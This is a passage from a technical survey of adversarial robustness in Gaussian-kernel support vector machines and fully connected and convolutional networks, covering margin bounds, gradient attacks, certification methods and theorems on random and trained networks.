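The same feature-space margin guarantees a smaller distance in input space when $\gamma$ is larger. For $m = 0.5$, the guaranteed distance is about 3.65 if $\gamma = 0.01$ but only about 0.37 if $\gamma = 1$. On a 28-by-28 image, this means that changes of up to 0.13 per pixel can't alter the classification in the first case, but the limit falls to 0.013 in the second.

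Neural networks have a similar gap. In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) point out that a network can have a wide margin in its next-to-last layer but a very small one in input space, because the earlier layers may stretch small differences. The Gaussian kernel, by contrast, stretches differences by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2\gamma}$.

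The guarantee is only a lower bound. The points $\phi(x)$ form a curved surface in feature space, and the nearest point on the boundary usually lies off that surface, so no input maps to it. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call a related feature-space bound "often over-conservative".

A machine with two training inputs, one from each class and a distance of 4 apart, shows how large the error can be. By symmetry, its boundary lies midway between them, at a distance of 2 from each, for every $\gamma$. The table compares this true distance with the guarantee and with the first-order estimate, which is the score divided by the length of its gradient.

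| $\gamma$ | Margin in feature space | Guaranteed distance | True distance | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 2 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.1 million |

The narrower kernel has a wider margin in feature space but a weaker guarantee. Its gradient also makes the boundary seem very far away. The boundary is actually in the same place for both machines, and none of these measures shows where it is.

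With more data, the guarantee can become almost useless. Suppose a hard-margin machine has $n$ training inputs, split evenly between the classes, and a kernel so narrow that its value for any two different training inputs is close to zero. Its feature-space margin is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 inputs and $\gamma = 0.5$, the guaranteed distance is 0.01. Yet such a machine gives an input the label of its nearest training example, so its boundary still runs roughly midway between neighbours from different classes.

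### Why gradient attacks stall

The gradient of the kernel score is

$$\nabla f(x) = 2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2}\,(x_i - x).$$

An attacker lowers the score by following the negative gradient, which leads away from support vectors of the positive class and towards those of the negative class. A support vector at distance $r$ contributes a term of length $2\gamma\alpha_i r e^{-\gamma r^2}$ to the gradient. This length is zero at the support vector itself, peaks at $r = 1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$ and then falls quickly towards zero. For $\alpha_i = 1$ and $r = 5$, the length is 0.078 when $\gamma = 0.01$ and about $10^{-10}$ when $\gamma = 1$.

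An attacker can compensate for a short gradient by rescaling every step, but the gradient may also point in the wrong direction. Suppose an attack on the two-point machine with $\gamma = 1$ starts 0.1 from the positive training input, on the side facing away from the negative one. The nearby positive point dominates the gradient, so the attack moves directly away from that point and from the boundary, and the score falls towards zero without crossing it. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the negative point dominates instead, and the same attack moves towards the boundary, which is equally close in both cases.

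Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found this pattern on handwritten digits. They trained support vector machines to tell 3s from 4s and gave a gradient attack 30 steps to change each prediction. At $\gamma = 0.01$ the attack always succeeded. At $\gamma = 0.05$ it succeeded on 53% of the 3s and 83% of the 4s, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it succeeded on only 5% of the 3s and 2% of the 4s. Test accuracy stayed between 99.5% and 99.8%, so narrowing the kernel seemed to protect the machine with little or no loss of accuracy.

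They traced the drop to the gap between the classes. At $\gamma = 0.125$, where the attack succeeded on less than 15% of digits, fewer than 1% of the support vectors lay within $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$ of one from the other class. At that distance the kernel has fallen to $e^{-4}$, about 0.02, so the other class's support vectors exert almost no pull on an image that leaves its own class.

Far from all the support vectors, the score approaches the offset $b$, so the sign of $b$ decides the class of the empty region. This can make one class much easier to attack than the other. Biggio and colleagues illustrate the difference with malware. An attacker only has to leave the enclosure if the boundary closes around the malicious examples, but if it closes around the benign ones, descent may end in an empty region that the machine still labels malicious. In Han and Rubinstein's test of a machine for 1s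 and 2s, the attack at $\gamma = 0.05$ succeeded on all of the 1s but only 17% of the 2s, perhaps because the boundary closed around the 1s.

### Giving the attack a direction again

The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues includes a density term that pulls the input towards known examples of the target class. This term works even where the score's gradient fails, because the attacker can give it a wider kernel than the classifier uses. In the two-point example with $\gamma = 1$, adding a pull of strength $\lambda = 3$ towards the negative training input, using a kernel with $\gamma = 0.01$, is just enough to reverse the first step, so that it moves towards the boundary.

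In the PDF experiment, the density term used a bandwidth of 10 keyword changes, so a benign file 30 changes away still had 5% of the weight it would have at distance zero. Adding this term let more malicious files evade the same Gaussian-kernel machine, so part of the machine's apparent robustness had come from the weakness of the attack without the term.

Han and Rubinstein tried a different remedy on machines that recognise all ten digits. These machines compute one score per class, and a gradient attack can lower the two highest scores together without changing their order. The new attack lowers the ratio $f_1/f_2$ of the top score to the runner-up, rather than $f_1$ alone. Moving away from the data doesn't help this attack when both scores shrink by the same factor, because the ratio stays the same.

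At $\gamma = 0.5$, the ordinary attack succeeded on about 24% of digits and the ratio attack on all of them. The ratio attack's changes had an average $\ell_1$ size of 17.8, slightly less than the 19.3 it needed against a linear machine trained on the same images. By this rough measure, the Gaussian kernel added no robustness.

The ratio attack has limits too. On a second set of digits, scanned from envelopes by the US Postal Service, it raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the runner-up's score was always negative. It also can't be used with two classes, where one score is the negative of the other and the ratio is always $-1$. The low success rates on pairs of digits were therefore measured without this stronger attack.

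### The case for Gaussian units

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial inputs to models behaving too linearly, which implies that a model built from Gaussian units should do better. They tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a confident answer only near certain points in input space. It resembles a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, but its training does not maximise a margin. They changed every pixel of handwritten digits by 0.25, using a single gradient step. The network got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A linear classifier for the ten digits got 99.9% wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

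When given 10,000 images of random noise, the RBF network never assigned any digit a probability above one half, whereas the linear classifier did so for 59.8% of the images and a deep network for 98.35%. Low confidence is useful if a system can refuse to answer or pass the case to a person. If it has to choose a class, an error rate of 55.4% under a single-gradient-step attack is still very poor, and a stronger attack might have raised it further.

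Vidnerová and Neruda, in *Vulnerability of machine learning models to adversarial examples* (2016), used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients to find images that looked like a given digit but that the model classified as a zero. The algorithm kept a population of 50 images and repeatedly mutated and recombined the best ones for 10,000 generations. In nine runs per model, it always fooled a fully connected network and a convolutional one, but never an RBF network or a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.

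However, the search also never fooled a linear support vector machine. Gradient attacks defeat linear machines on these digits almost every time, so the search must have missed adversarial inputs. The Gaussian-kernel machine also misclassified several images that the search had produced for other models, although people could still read them. The experiment shows that this machine was harder to fool with this search, but it is weak evidence of how far the machine's boundary was from the digits.

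Nar and colleagues accept that Gaussian-kernel machines are robust, but they too question whether the kernel is the reason, because these machines are also trained differently from neural networks. A support vector machine ends up with the same boundary whatever algorithm trains it, while a neural network's boundary depends on how gradient descent reaches it. Nar and colleagues' premise that Gaussian-kernel machines are robust goes further than Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence, which came from an RBF network that was wrong on most adversarial inputs.

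### Newer attacks and the role of the loss

Yadav and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They attacked kernel machines and neural networks with two gradient methods (projected gradient descent and a version of AutoAttack, a standard test suite) and counted whichever attack was more effective. On small images of clothing, handwritten digits and Japanese characters, kernel machines usually lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary networks as the perturbation budget grew. They contrast this with a 2021 thesis by Wang, which found that Gaussian-kernel machines were not robust, and conclude that these machines are robust when properly tuned.

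Yadav and colleagues' results also show how much robustness depends on the training loss. When each pixel of a Japanese character could change by up to 40/255, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel kept 16.2% accuracy. Kernel logistic regression, which uses the same kernel but a logistic loss, kept 73.4%, and kernel ridge regression, which uses squared error, kept 12.5%. So the kernel alone does not make a classifier robust against changes of this size. They tuned the kernel width separately for each model, which may account for some of the difference.

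To check that flat gradients had not misled them, they also ran an attack called SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby images. SPSA did more damage than the gradient attacks on only one model, an approximate one with a different kernel. This is good evidence that faulty gradients did not mislead them, but SPSA also needs nearby images to produce different losses, so it can stall in a truly flat region. The gradient attacks all used the cross-entropy loss, which depends on differences between class scores. Han and Rubinstein had used ratios instead because an attack on the difference can fail in the same way as ordinary gradient descent.

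Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, though they think this unlikely because the loss should be smooth. But in the two-point example, the loss is smooth and descent still goes the wrong way. They also found that narrower kernels made the models more robust. This could be a real effect, because a very narrow kernel approaches the nearest-neighbour rule, whose boundary stays well away from the training examples if the classes are far apart.

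### What certificates can prove

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that an input is robust, because it covers every perturbation within the budget. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, start with the range of values that each pixel can take. From these they compute a range for the distance to each support vector, then for each kernel value, and finally for the score. If the whole range of scores has the same sign, no attack within the budget can succeed. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

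These ranges can be too wide. Different kernel values usually reach their extremes on different images, but adding up their separate ranges allows for all the extremes at once. The verifier, called SAVer, reduces this error by tracking some of the connections between the values.

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, improved on it by rewriting the kernel machine as a small network that squares differences, adds them up and applies an exponential. They then solved a relaxed version of the attacker's problem to get a lower bound on the score under any attack. A bound above zero proves that an input in the positive class is robust.

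Liu and colleagues compared their method with SAVer on the first 100 test images for each of two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items. The results were identical for linear machines, where SAVer was already exact. For Gaussian-kernel machines, the new method proved clearly more images robust. The machines had the same settings in both tests, so SAVer had been underestimating their robustness, whereas a weak attack overestimates it. For the same budget, Liu and colleagues could prove fewer 4s and 9s robust than 0s and 1s, which they attributed to 4s and 9s being similar. Their method handles only two classes at a time.

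### The cost in accuracy

A Gaussian kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so it can treat two pictures of the same thing as unrelated. For example, an image might show a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 1, an $\ell_2$ distance of 6.3. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the kernel between the two images is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. An attack that changes every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.25 moves the image a similar distance, 7. A kernel narrow enough to ignore the attack will also fail to connect the shifted line with the original, unless the training data contain lines in many positions.

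This does little harm with small, centred digits, because there are enough similar examples, and Han and Rubinstein's ten-digit machine with $\gamma = 0.5$ still reached 94.8% accuracy. Photographs vary far more than these digits do. Goodfellow and colleagues note that RBF units generalise poorly because they are not invariant to any significant transformation. They tried to overcome this with deep networks of RBF units, but every version that resisted attack had a high error even on its training data.

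Yadav and colleagues restrict their main comparison to simpler datasets, on which kernel machines can compete with neural networks. Even on these datasets, kernel logistic regression, their most robust model, was less accurate on unaltered images than almost all the others. In a brief test on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, kernel machines did better under attack than fully connected networks in four of five cases, by up to 4 percentage points. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines against $\ell_2$ attacks and better against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

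Learning which combinations of pixels matter raised a Gaussian-kernel model's accuracy on photographs of house numbers by 20 percentage points and made it the most robust model in that test. But on other datasets, models that learned features this way were often less robust than those with a fixed kernel, and further rounds of learning could make them even less robust.

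## A fully connected network on handwritten digits, before and after training

Unlike a Gaussian-kernel machine, a fully connected network passes an input through several layers, each of which can enlarge or shrink a small change. The input gradient is the product of these effects. How easily the network can be fooled depends largely on the size of this gradient relative to the score, and that ratio can be large even before training.

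### How a small change passes through the layers

In a ReLU network, a hidden unit is on when its weighted sum is above zero and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the first hidden layer by $D^{(1)} W^{(0)} \delta$, where the diagonal matrix $D^{(1)}$ has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Each later layer multiplies the change again, so with $L$ hidden layers the input gradient is

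$$\nabla f(x)^\top = W^{(L)} D^{(L)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(0)}.$$

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no offsets is small enough to work through by hand. Let its weights be

$$W^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $x = (0.6,\ 0.4)$ gives hidden values of 1.6 and 1.4 and a score of 0.2. Both units are on, so the gradient is $(1, -1)$. The perturbation $(-0.1,\ 0.1)$ changes the hidden values by $-0.1$ and $+0.1$ and lowers the score by 0.2, which moves the input to the decision boundary. The perturbation $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ has the same length but changes the hidden values three times as much, raising both by 0.3. The score stays the same because the output layer subtracts one hidden value from the other.

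Multiplying the norms of the layers gives an upper limit on the gradient:

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \|W^{(L)}\| \cdots \|W^{(1)}\|\,\|W^{(0)}\|.$$

Here the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Switching units off never lengthens a vector, so the product of the two layers' norms limits how fast the score can change, whatever the input. In the example the norms are 3 and 1.41 and their product is 4.24, so an input with a score of 0.2 must be at least 0.2 / 4.24 = 0.047 from the boundary. The true distance is 0.141, three times as far, because the direction that the first layer stretches most has no effect on the score.

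The product also does not depend on which units are on. Suppose the second hidden unit has an offset of $-1.5$, which turns it off at this input, and an output offset of $-1.4$ brings the score back to 0.2. The gradient is now $(2, 1)$ and the boundary is only 0.089 away, but the product of norms is still 4.24.

The gap can grow quickly with depth. Two ReLU units can compute $|x|$ as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, which never changes faster than $x$ does, although the layer norms multiply to 2. Ten such stages in a row still compute $|x|$, but the product of the layer norms is 1,024. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows that some classifiers have strong guarantees based on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere. The limitation comes from the simple method of computing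 that constant.

### The first attacks on digit networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked several classifiers trained on MNIST, the standard set of 28-by-28 handwritten digits. Two of them were fully connected networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, 100 per layer in one and 200 in the other. For each digit and a chosen wrong class $t$, they minimised

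$$c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\ t)$$

while keeping every pixel in the valid range, and adjusted $c$ to find a small perturbation that produced the wrong answer. The search gives only an upper bound on the robust distance.

The two networks misclassified 1.64% and 1.54% of ordinary test digits. The perturbations that fooled them had an average root mean square of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, or $\ell_2$ norms of about 1.6 and 1.8. A linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% was fooled by perturbations averaging 0.062. The hidden layers had therefore cut the test error by more than three quarters, but had almost no effect on the size of the perturbation needed. A much stronger penalty on the linear classifier's weights raised the average perturbation needed to fool it to 0.14, but also raised its test error to 20%.

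Random noise was far less damaging. With a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, about 15 times as large as the perturbations, it made the digits hardly readable, but about half of the classifications were still correct. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial inputs lie in "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, and suggested that these pockets might still exist near almost every test image, much as there are rational numbers near every real number.

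Szegedy and colleagues also calculated layer norms, which limit how much each layer can enlarge a change to its input. They did this for AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and not for their digit networks. The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues warn that large limits do not prove that adversarial inputs exist, although small ones would rule them out. With limits this large, nothing in the individual layers prevents a tiny change from growing.

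### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr),$$

where $J$ is the training loss. Every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so the attack needs only one pass of backpropagation. In the two-input example, a budget of 0.1 gives exactly the perturbation $(-0.1,\ 0.1)$ that reached the boundary.

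At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the attack caused the 99.9% error already reported for a softmax classifier, which is a linear classifier of the ten digits. The error was 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, with pixels scaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

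Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks can be fooled because they are too linear. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear functions are easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their linear range. If the score behaves linearly, small changes to many pixels add up as they do in a linear classifier. Researchers had usually suspected that the networks were too nonlinear, with scores that change so sharply that tiny regions of error appear everywhere. But when Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the attack direction, they found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with tiny regions of error.

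Further support comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), in which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds and strengths of protection, then attacked them with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the loss gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable each network was, regardless of how it was trained. So the linear approximation accounts for most of the damage when changes are too small to see.

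It is less exact over longer distances. A step of 0.25 per pixel has an $\ell_2$ norm of 7, about four times that of the perturbations Szegedy and colleagues found by search, although the networks differed and a sign step isn't designed to be short in that norm. After the attack, the maxout network still classified about a tenth of the digits correctly, and the linear classifier almost none. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's measurements, described earlier, the gradient likewise gave a good direction but often a poor estimate of distance.

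Linearity also can't be enough to cause adversarial inputs, since Tanay and Griffin's linear machine for half-black images had none. The gradient must also be large relative to the score, and Goodfellow and colleagues' argument doesn't explain why a network's gradient would be.

### Networks that have never been trained

One answer is that networks start there. Before training, the weights are random numbers, and a random linear score already has the problem. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random weight vector $w$ is nearly perpendicular to any given input $x$, so $|w^\top x|$ is typically about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by $\|w\|$ gives a distance to the boundary of about

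$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

That is 3.6% of the length of the input for a digit with 784 pixels, and 0.23% for a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for any fixed nonzero input $x$ and almost any random weights in a ReLU network, following the gradient for a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the score. Their proof covers networks of fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs and showed that a single gradient step is enough.

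Their network has $m$ hidden units and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\ w_j^\top x).$$

Each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the entries of $w_j$ are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a change of length 1 has relative size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The proof has three steps.

1. The score is small. The random signs $a_j$ make the $m$ terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt{m}$. After division by $\sqrt{m}$, the score has a typical size of 0.71, however wide the network is.
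2. The gradient is not small. It equals $\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum a_j w_j$, taken over the units that are on. About half of them are, each $w_j$ has a length close to 1, and the random signs cancel the cross terms on average. The gradient therefore has a length of about 0.71 as well, and the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is about 1.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. Moving the input by 1 typically changes $w_j^\top x$ by $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for a digit. Only units that were already very close to zero can switch, about 1% of them for a typical direction. This alters the gradient by roughly 15% of its length.

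If the gradient changes by no more than 15% along the way, a step 18% longer than the first-order estimate is sure to cross the boundary.

The third step takes most of the technical work. The attacker computes the direction from the weights, so an estimate for a typical direction isn't enough. Bubeck and colleagues bound the change of the gradient in every direction at once, which works only if the number of hidden units grows more slowly than exponentially with $d$. Daniely and Schacham instead prove that the gradient stays above a minimum length throughout the region, so the score must keep falling as the attacker moves against the gradient, even if the gradient changes direction.

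Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as confirming the hypothesis that networks are too linear. They add that for ReLU networks, a step along $\sum a_j w_j$ would also work. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so adding or subtracting a single perturbation could change the network's answer for most inputs, as it could for a linear classifier.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that one step also suffices in deeper networks, as long as the depth is fixed and no layer is exponentially wider than another. Their constants get worse with each layer, and they showed that some limit on depth is unavoidable. If the number of layers grows like a power of $d$, a random network computes an almost constant function, so no small change to the input can alter its answer.

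That kind of robustness is useless for classification. Montanari and Wu (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that if a deep network gives each of the two answers on a sizable share of the possible inputs, geometry alone guarantees that it has adversarial inputs. In high dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere is close to the border of any region that covers a fixed share of it. A single gradient step might still fail to reach that border, because a random network's score becomes rougher with depth.

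Montanari and Wu also removed the limit on width. They prove that the score is nearly linear along the gradient and make no claim about other directions. The gradient depends on the first-layer weights mainly through the values $w_j^\top x$, and the rest of each weight vector is still random and independent, which lets them calculate how the score changes along the gradient. Their theorem covers most activation functions and networks of any width, so extreme width alone provides no protection. It also extends to the limit of infinite width, where a random network becomes a Gaussian process.

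### The same result for convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that a similar theorem would hold for convolutional networks. Proving this is difficult because a convolutional network uses the same filter at every position, so the entries of the large matrix that describes a layer are not independent.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoided this matrix with a geometric argument about rotations. Rotating an input in a certain way has the same effect on the distribution of scores as drawing new random filters, so a small rotation is usually enough to reach an input whose score has the opposite sign. The theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth with no upper limit on width. It doesn't show how to find the perturbation, and the distance it guarantees is larger than $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ for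 some inputs, where $d$ is the total number of input values.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps for a narrower class of networks. With at least 95% probability, one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the score. If most input values are well away from zero, that length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, which matches the result for fully connected networks. This is essentially the best possible general result, because a random linear score needs a change of that size.

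Their proof follows the same three steps, using a Fourier decomposition to handle the repeated weights. Before its activation function, a convolutional layer acts separately on each spatial frequency of an image. At each frequency, the layer reduces to a small random matrix, and standard methods can bound how much that matrix stretches its input. If the same bound holds at every frequency, it also holds for the whole layer.

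The theorem requires smooth activation functions. This rules out the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for the ReLU too. The network's depth must be fixed, and the number of channels must not increase too much from one layer to the next. Handwritten digits fit the condition on input values poorly because most of their pixels are black, with a value of zero. For such an image, the guaranteed step is longer relative to the image than the formula suggests.

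### Larger images, larger gradients

These theorems measure perturbations in the $\ell_2$ norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied how increasing the number of pixels affects a network's vulnerability to an attacker who can change every pixel by a fixed amount. For this kind of attack, the relevant quantity is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient.

They start with a single unit that has $d$ inputs. Standard initialization gives the weights a variance inversely proportional to $d$, which keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sizes of all $d$ weights add up to about $\sqrt{d}$. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the damage would grow in proportion to $d$ because they treated the average weight as fixed.

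Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth applies to whole ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. A deeper or wider network has more paths from a pixel to the output, but the starting weights along those paths are smaller, and the two effects cancel. The result covers fully connected and convolutional layers, but not networks with shortcut connections between layers. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with its mean, makes the gradients smaller.

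To see whether the pattern survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights on each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 times larger for the largest images than for the smallest. Vulnerability rose with the gradient norm. Training against attacks weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it.

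This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, whose support vector machine was no easier to fool after they enlarged the digits. The difference may lie in the training method. Training a support vector machine favours short weight vectors, so it can divide a pixel's old weight among 64 copies, and the sum of the absolute weights stays the same. Gradient descent starts from random weights, and in a fully connected first layer the weights on identical pixels receive identical updates, so their initial differences remain. These differences have no effect on ordinary enlarged images, in which the copies are equal, but an attacker can change each copy separately.

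### Trained weights are not random

The theorems all concern untrained networks, which nobody uses in practice. An untrained network's outputs have nothing to do with the true labels, so a change of sign isn't meaningfully a mistake. Training makes the weights depend on the data, and it could in principle make the score large and the gradient small around every image. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) justifies studying random networks on the grounds that they are simple enough to analyse and that training begins with one.

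In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to separate even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled each digit to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is exactly 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial input a few units away. The theorem predicts a distance of this order of magnitude for random weights, but the agreement doesn't show that the cause is the same in trained networks.

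*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial answer. In lazy training, a very wide network fits its training data while each hidden unit's weights hardly move. The paper considers two-layer ReLU networks with $m$ hidden units and $d$-dimensional inputs, in which no unit's weight vector has moved by more than a constant divided by $\sqrt{m}$. With high probability over the starting weights, every such network has a worst-case error of at least 90% for perturbations of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. This holds whichever algorithm moved the weights, so even training against attacks can't help unless it moves them further.

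However, the theorem is about very large inputs. For an input with $d$ values, it requires at least $d^{2.4}$ hidden units and at most a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. For a digit with 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 8.8 million units and the upper limit is about 141 if the unspecified constant is 1. With that constant, no width satisfies both conditions until the input has about three million values. The experiments are therefore more informative for images of ordinary size. When trained two-layer networks were attacked, their accuracy dropped sharply at perturbations of about the predicted size, but accuracy under attack rose when Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values.

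The scale of the starting weights also matters. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) shows that lazy training from large random weights preserves an additional weakness that the network had at the start.

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), networks trained well past their lowest test loss often had loss gradients of almost zero at points away from the decision boundary, while random networks did not. These small gradients may reflect only the trained networks' confidence, as with the sigmoid outputs described earlier, and don't mean that the boundary has moved away.

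Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap widened with $\sqrt{d}$. They suggest that away from the training points, a network tends to return to the kind of gradients it had before training.

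## Why gradient training can miss a robust network that exists

Random starting weights are one source of large input gradients, and training can leave some of them in place. Many different weight settings also fit the data, and training tends to reach some kinds rather than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and first studied it to explain why large networks do well on new data. On some data, it also leads gradient descent to an easily fooled network even though a robust one exists.

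### A margin measured in weights

The logistic loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, which never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up the weights. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction, meaning their sizes relative to each other, can converge. In a two-layer ReLU network with offsets only in the hidden layer, doubling every weight and offset multiplies the score by four but leaves every prediction unchanged, so the network's robustness depends only on the direction.

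Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out which directions training can approach. For ReLU networks their theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is on the correct side, the weights $\theta$ head towards a stationary point of

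$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

At a stationary point, no small change of the weights improves matters to first order, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

For a linear score without an offset, this is exactly the problem that a hard-margin support vector machine solves, and gradient descent on the logistic loss does approach that machine. Its margin, $1/\|w\|_2$, is a distance between inputs and the boundary. In a network, $\theta$ contains the weights of every layer, and the corresponding quantity is the parameter-space margin,

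$$\frac{\min_i\, y_i f(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^L},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. It measures how confidently the network fits its training points for the size of its weights.

The two kinds of margin are related. Lyu and Li note that dividing the parameter-space margin by a limit on how fast the score can change gives a lower bound on the robust distance. When they trained convolutional networks for longer, the parameter-space margin grew and the networks became noticeably harder to fool. But a lower bound can be far below the true distance, so a network with a larger parameter-space margin can still have a closer boundary.

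### A robust network with one neuron per example

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that gradient training misses an existing robust network for a family of datasets. Each input has $d$ values and length $\sqrt d$, and any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. The inputs are therefore far apart, which leaves plenty of room for a classifier's boundary.

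Take $d = 10{,}000$ and 2,500 exactly perpendicular inputs, half in each class. For instance, each input could have the value 100 at its own position and zeros elsewhere. Every input has length 100 and any two are 141 apart, so the best possible robust distance is about 71.

A robust network for such data needs one hidden neuron per example. If no two inputs have an inner product larger than $\kappa d$ in size, the network is

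$$f(x) = \sum_j y_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{2\,x_j^\top x}{d(1-\kappa)} - \frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}\right).$$

At a training input $x_i$, the neuron built from $x_i$ has the value 1. Every other neuron has a value of $-1$ or less before the ReLU, so it outputs 0. A perturbation must be longer than $\frac{1-\kappa}{4}\sqrt d$ to change the prediction. For perpendicular inputs, $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the guaranteed radius can be nearly 25.

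The robust distance in the example is larger than the general guarantee. With $\kappa = 0$, moving the input by $r$ changes any neuron's pre-ReLU value by at most $0.02r$. The correct neuron stays on and all the others stay off until $r$ reaches 50, so the true robust distance is 50.

### Where training ends up

Now suppose that gradient flow trains a two-layer ReLU network on the same data. Let $m$ be the number of examples, $p$ the largest inner product in size between two of them, and $c$ the share of the smaller class. Vardi and colleagues proved that if

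$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

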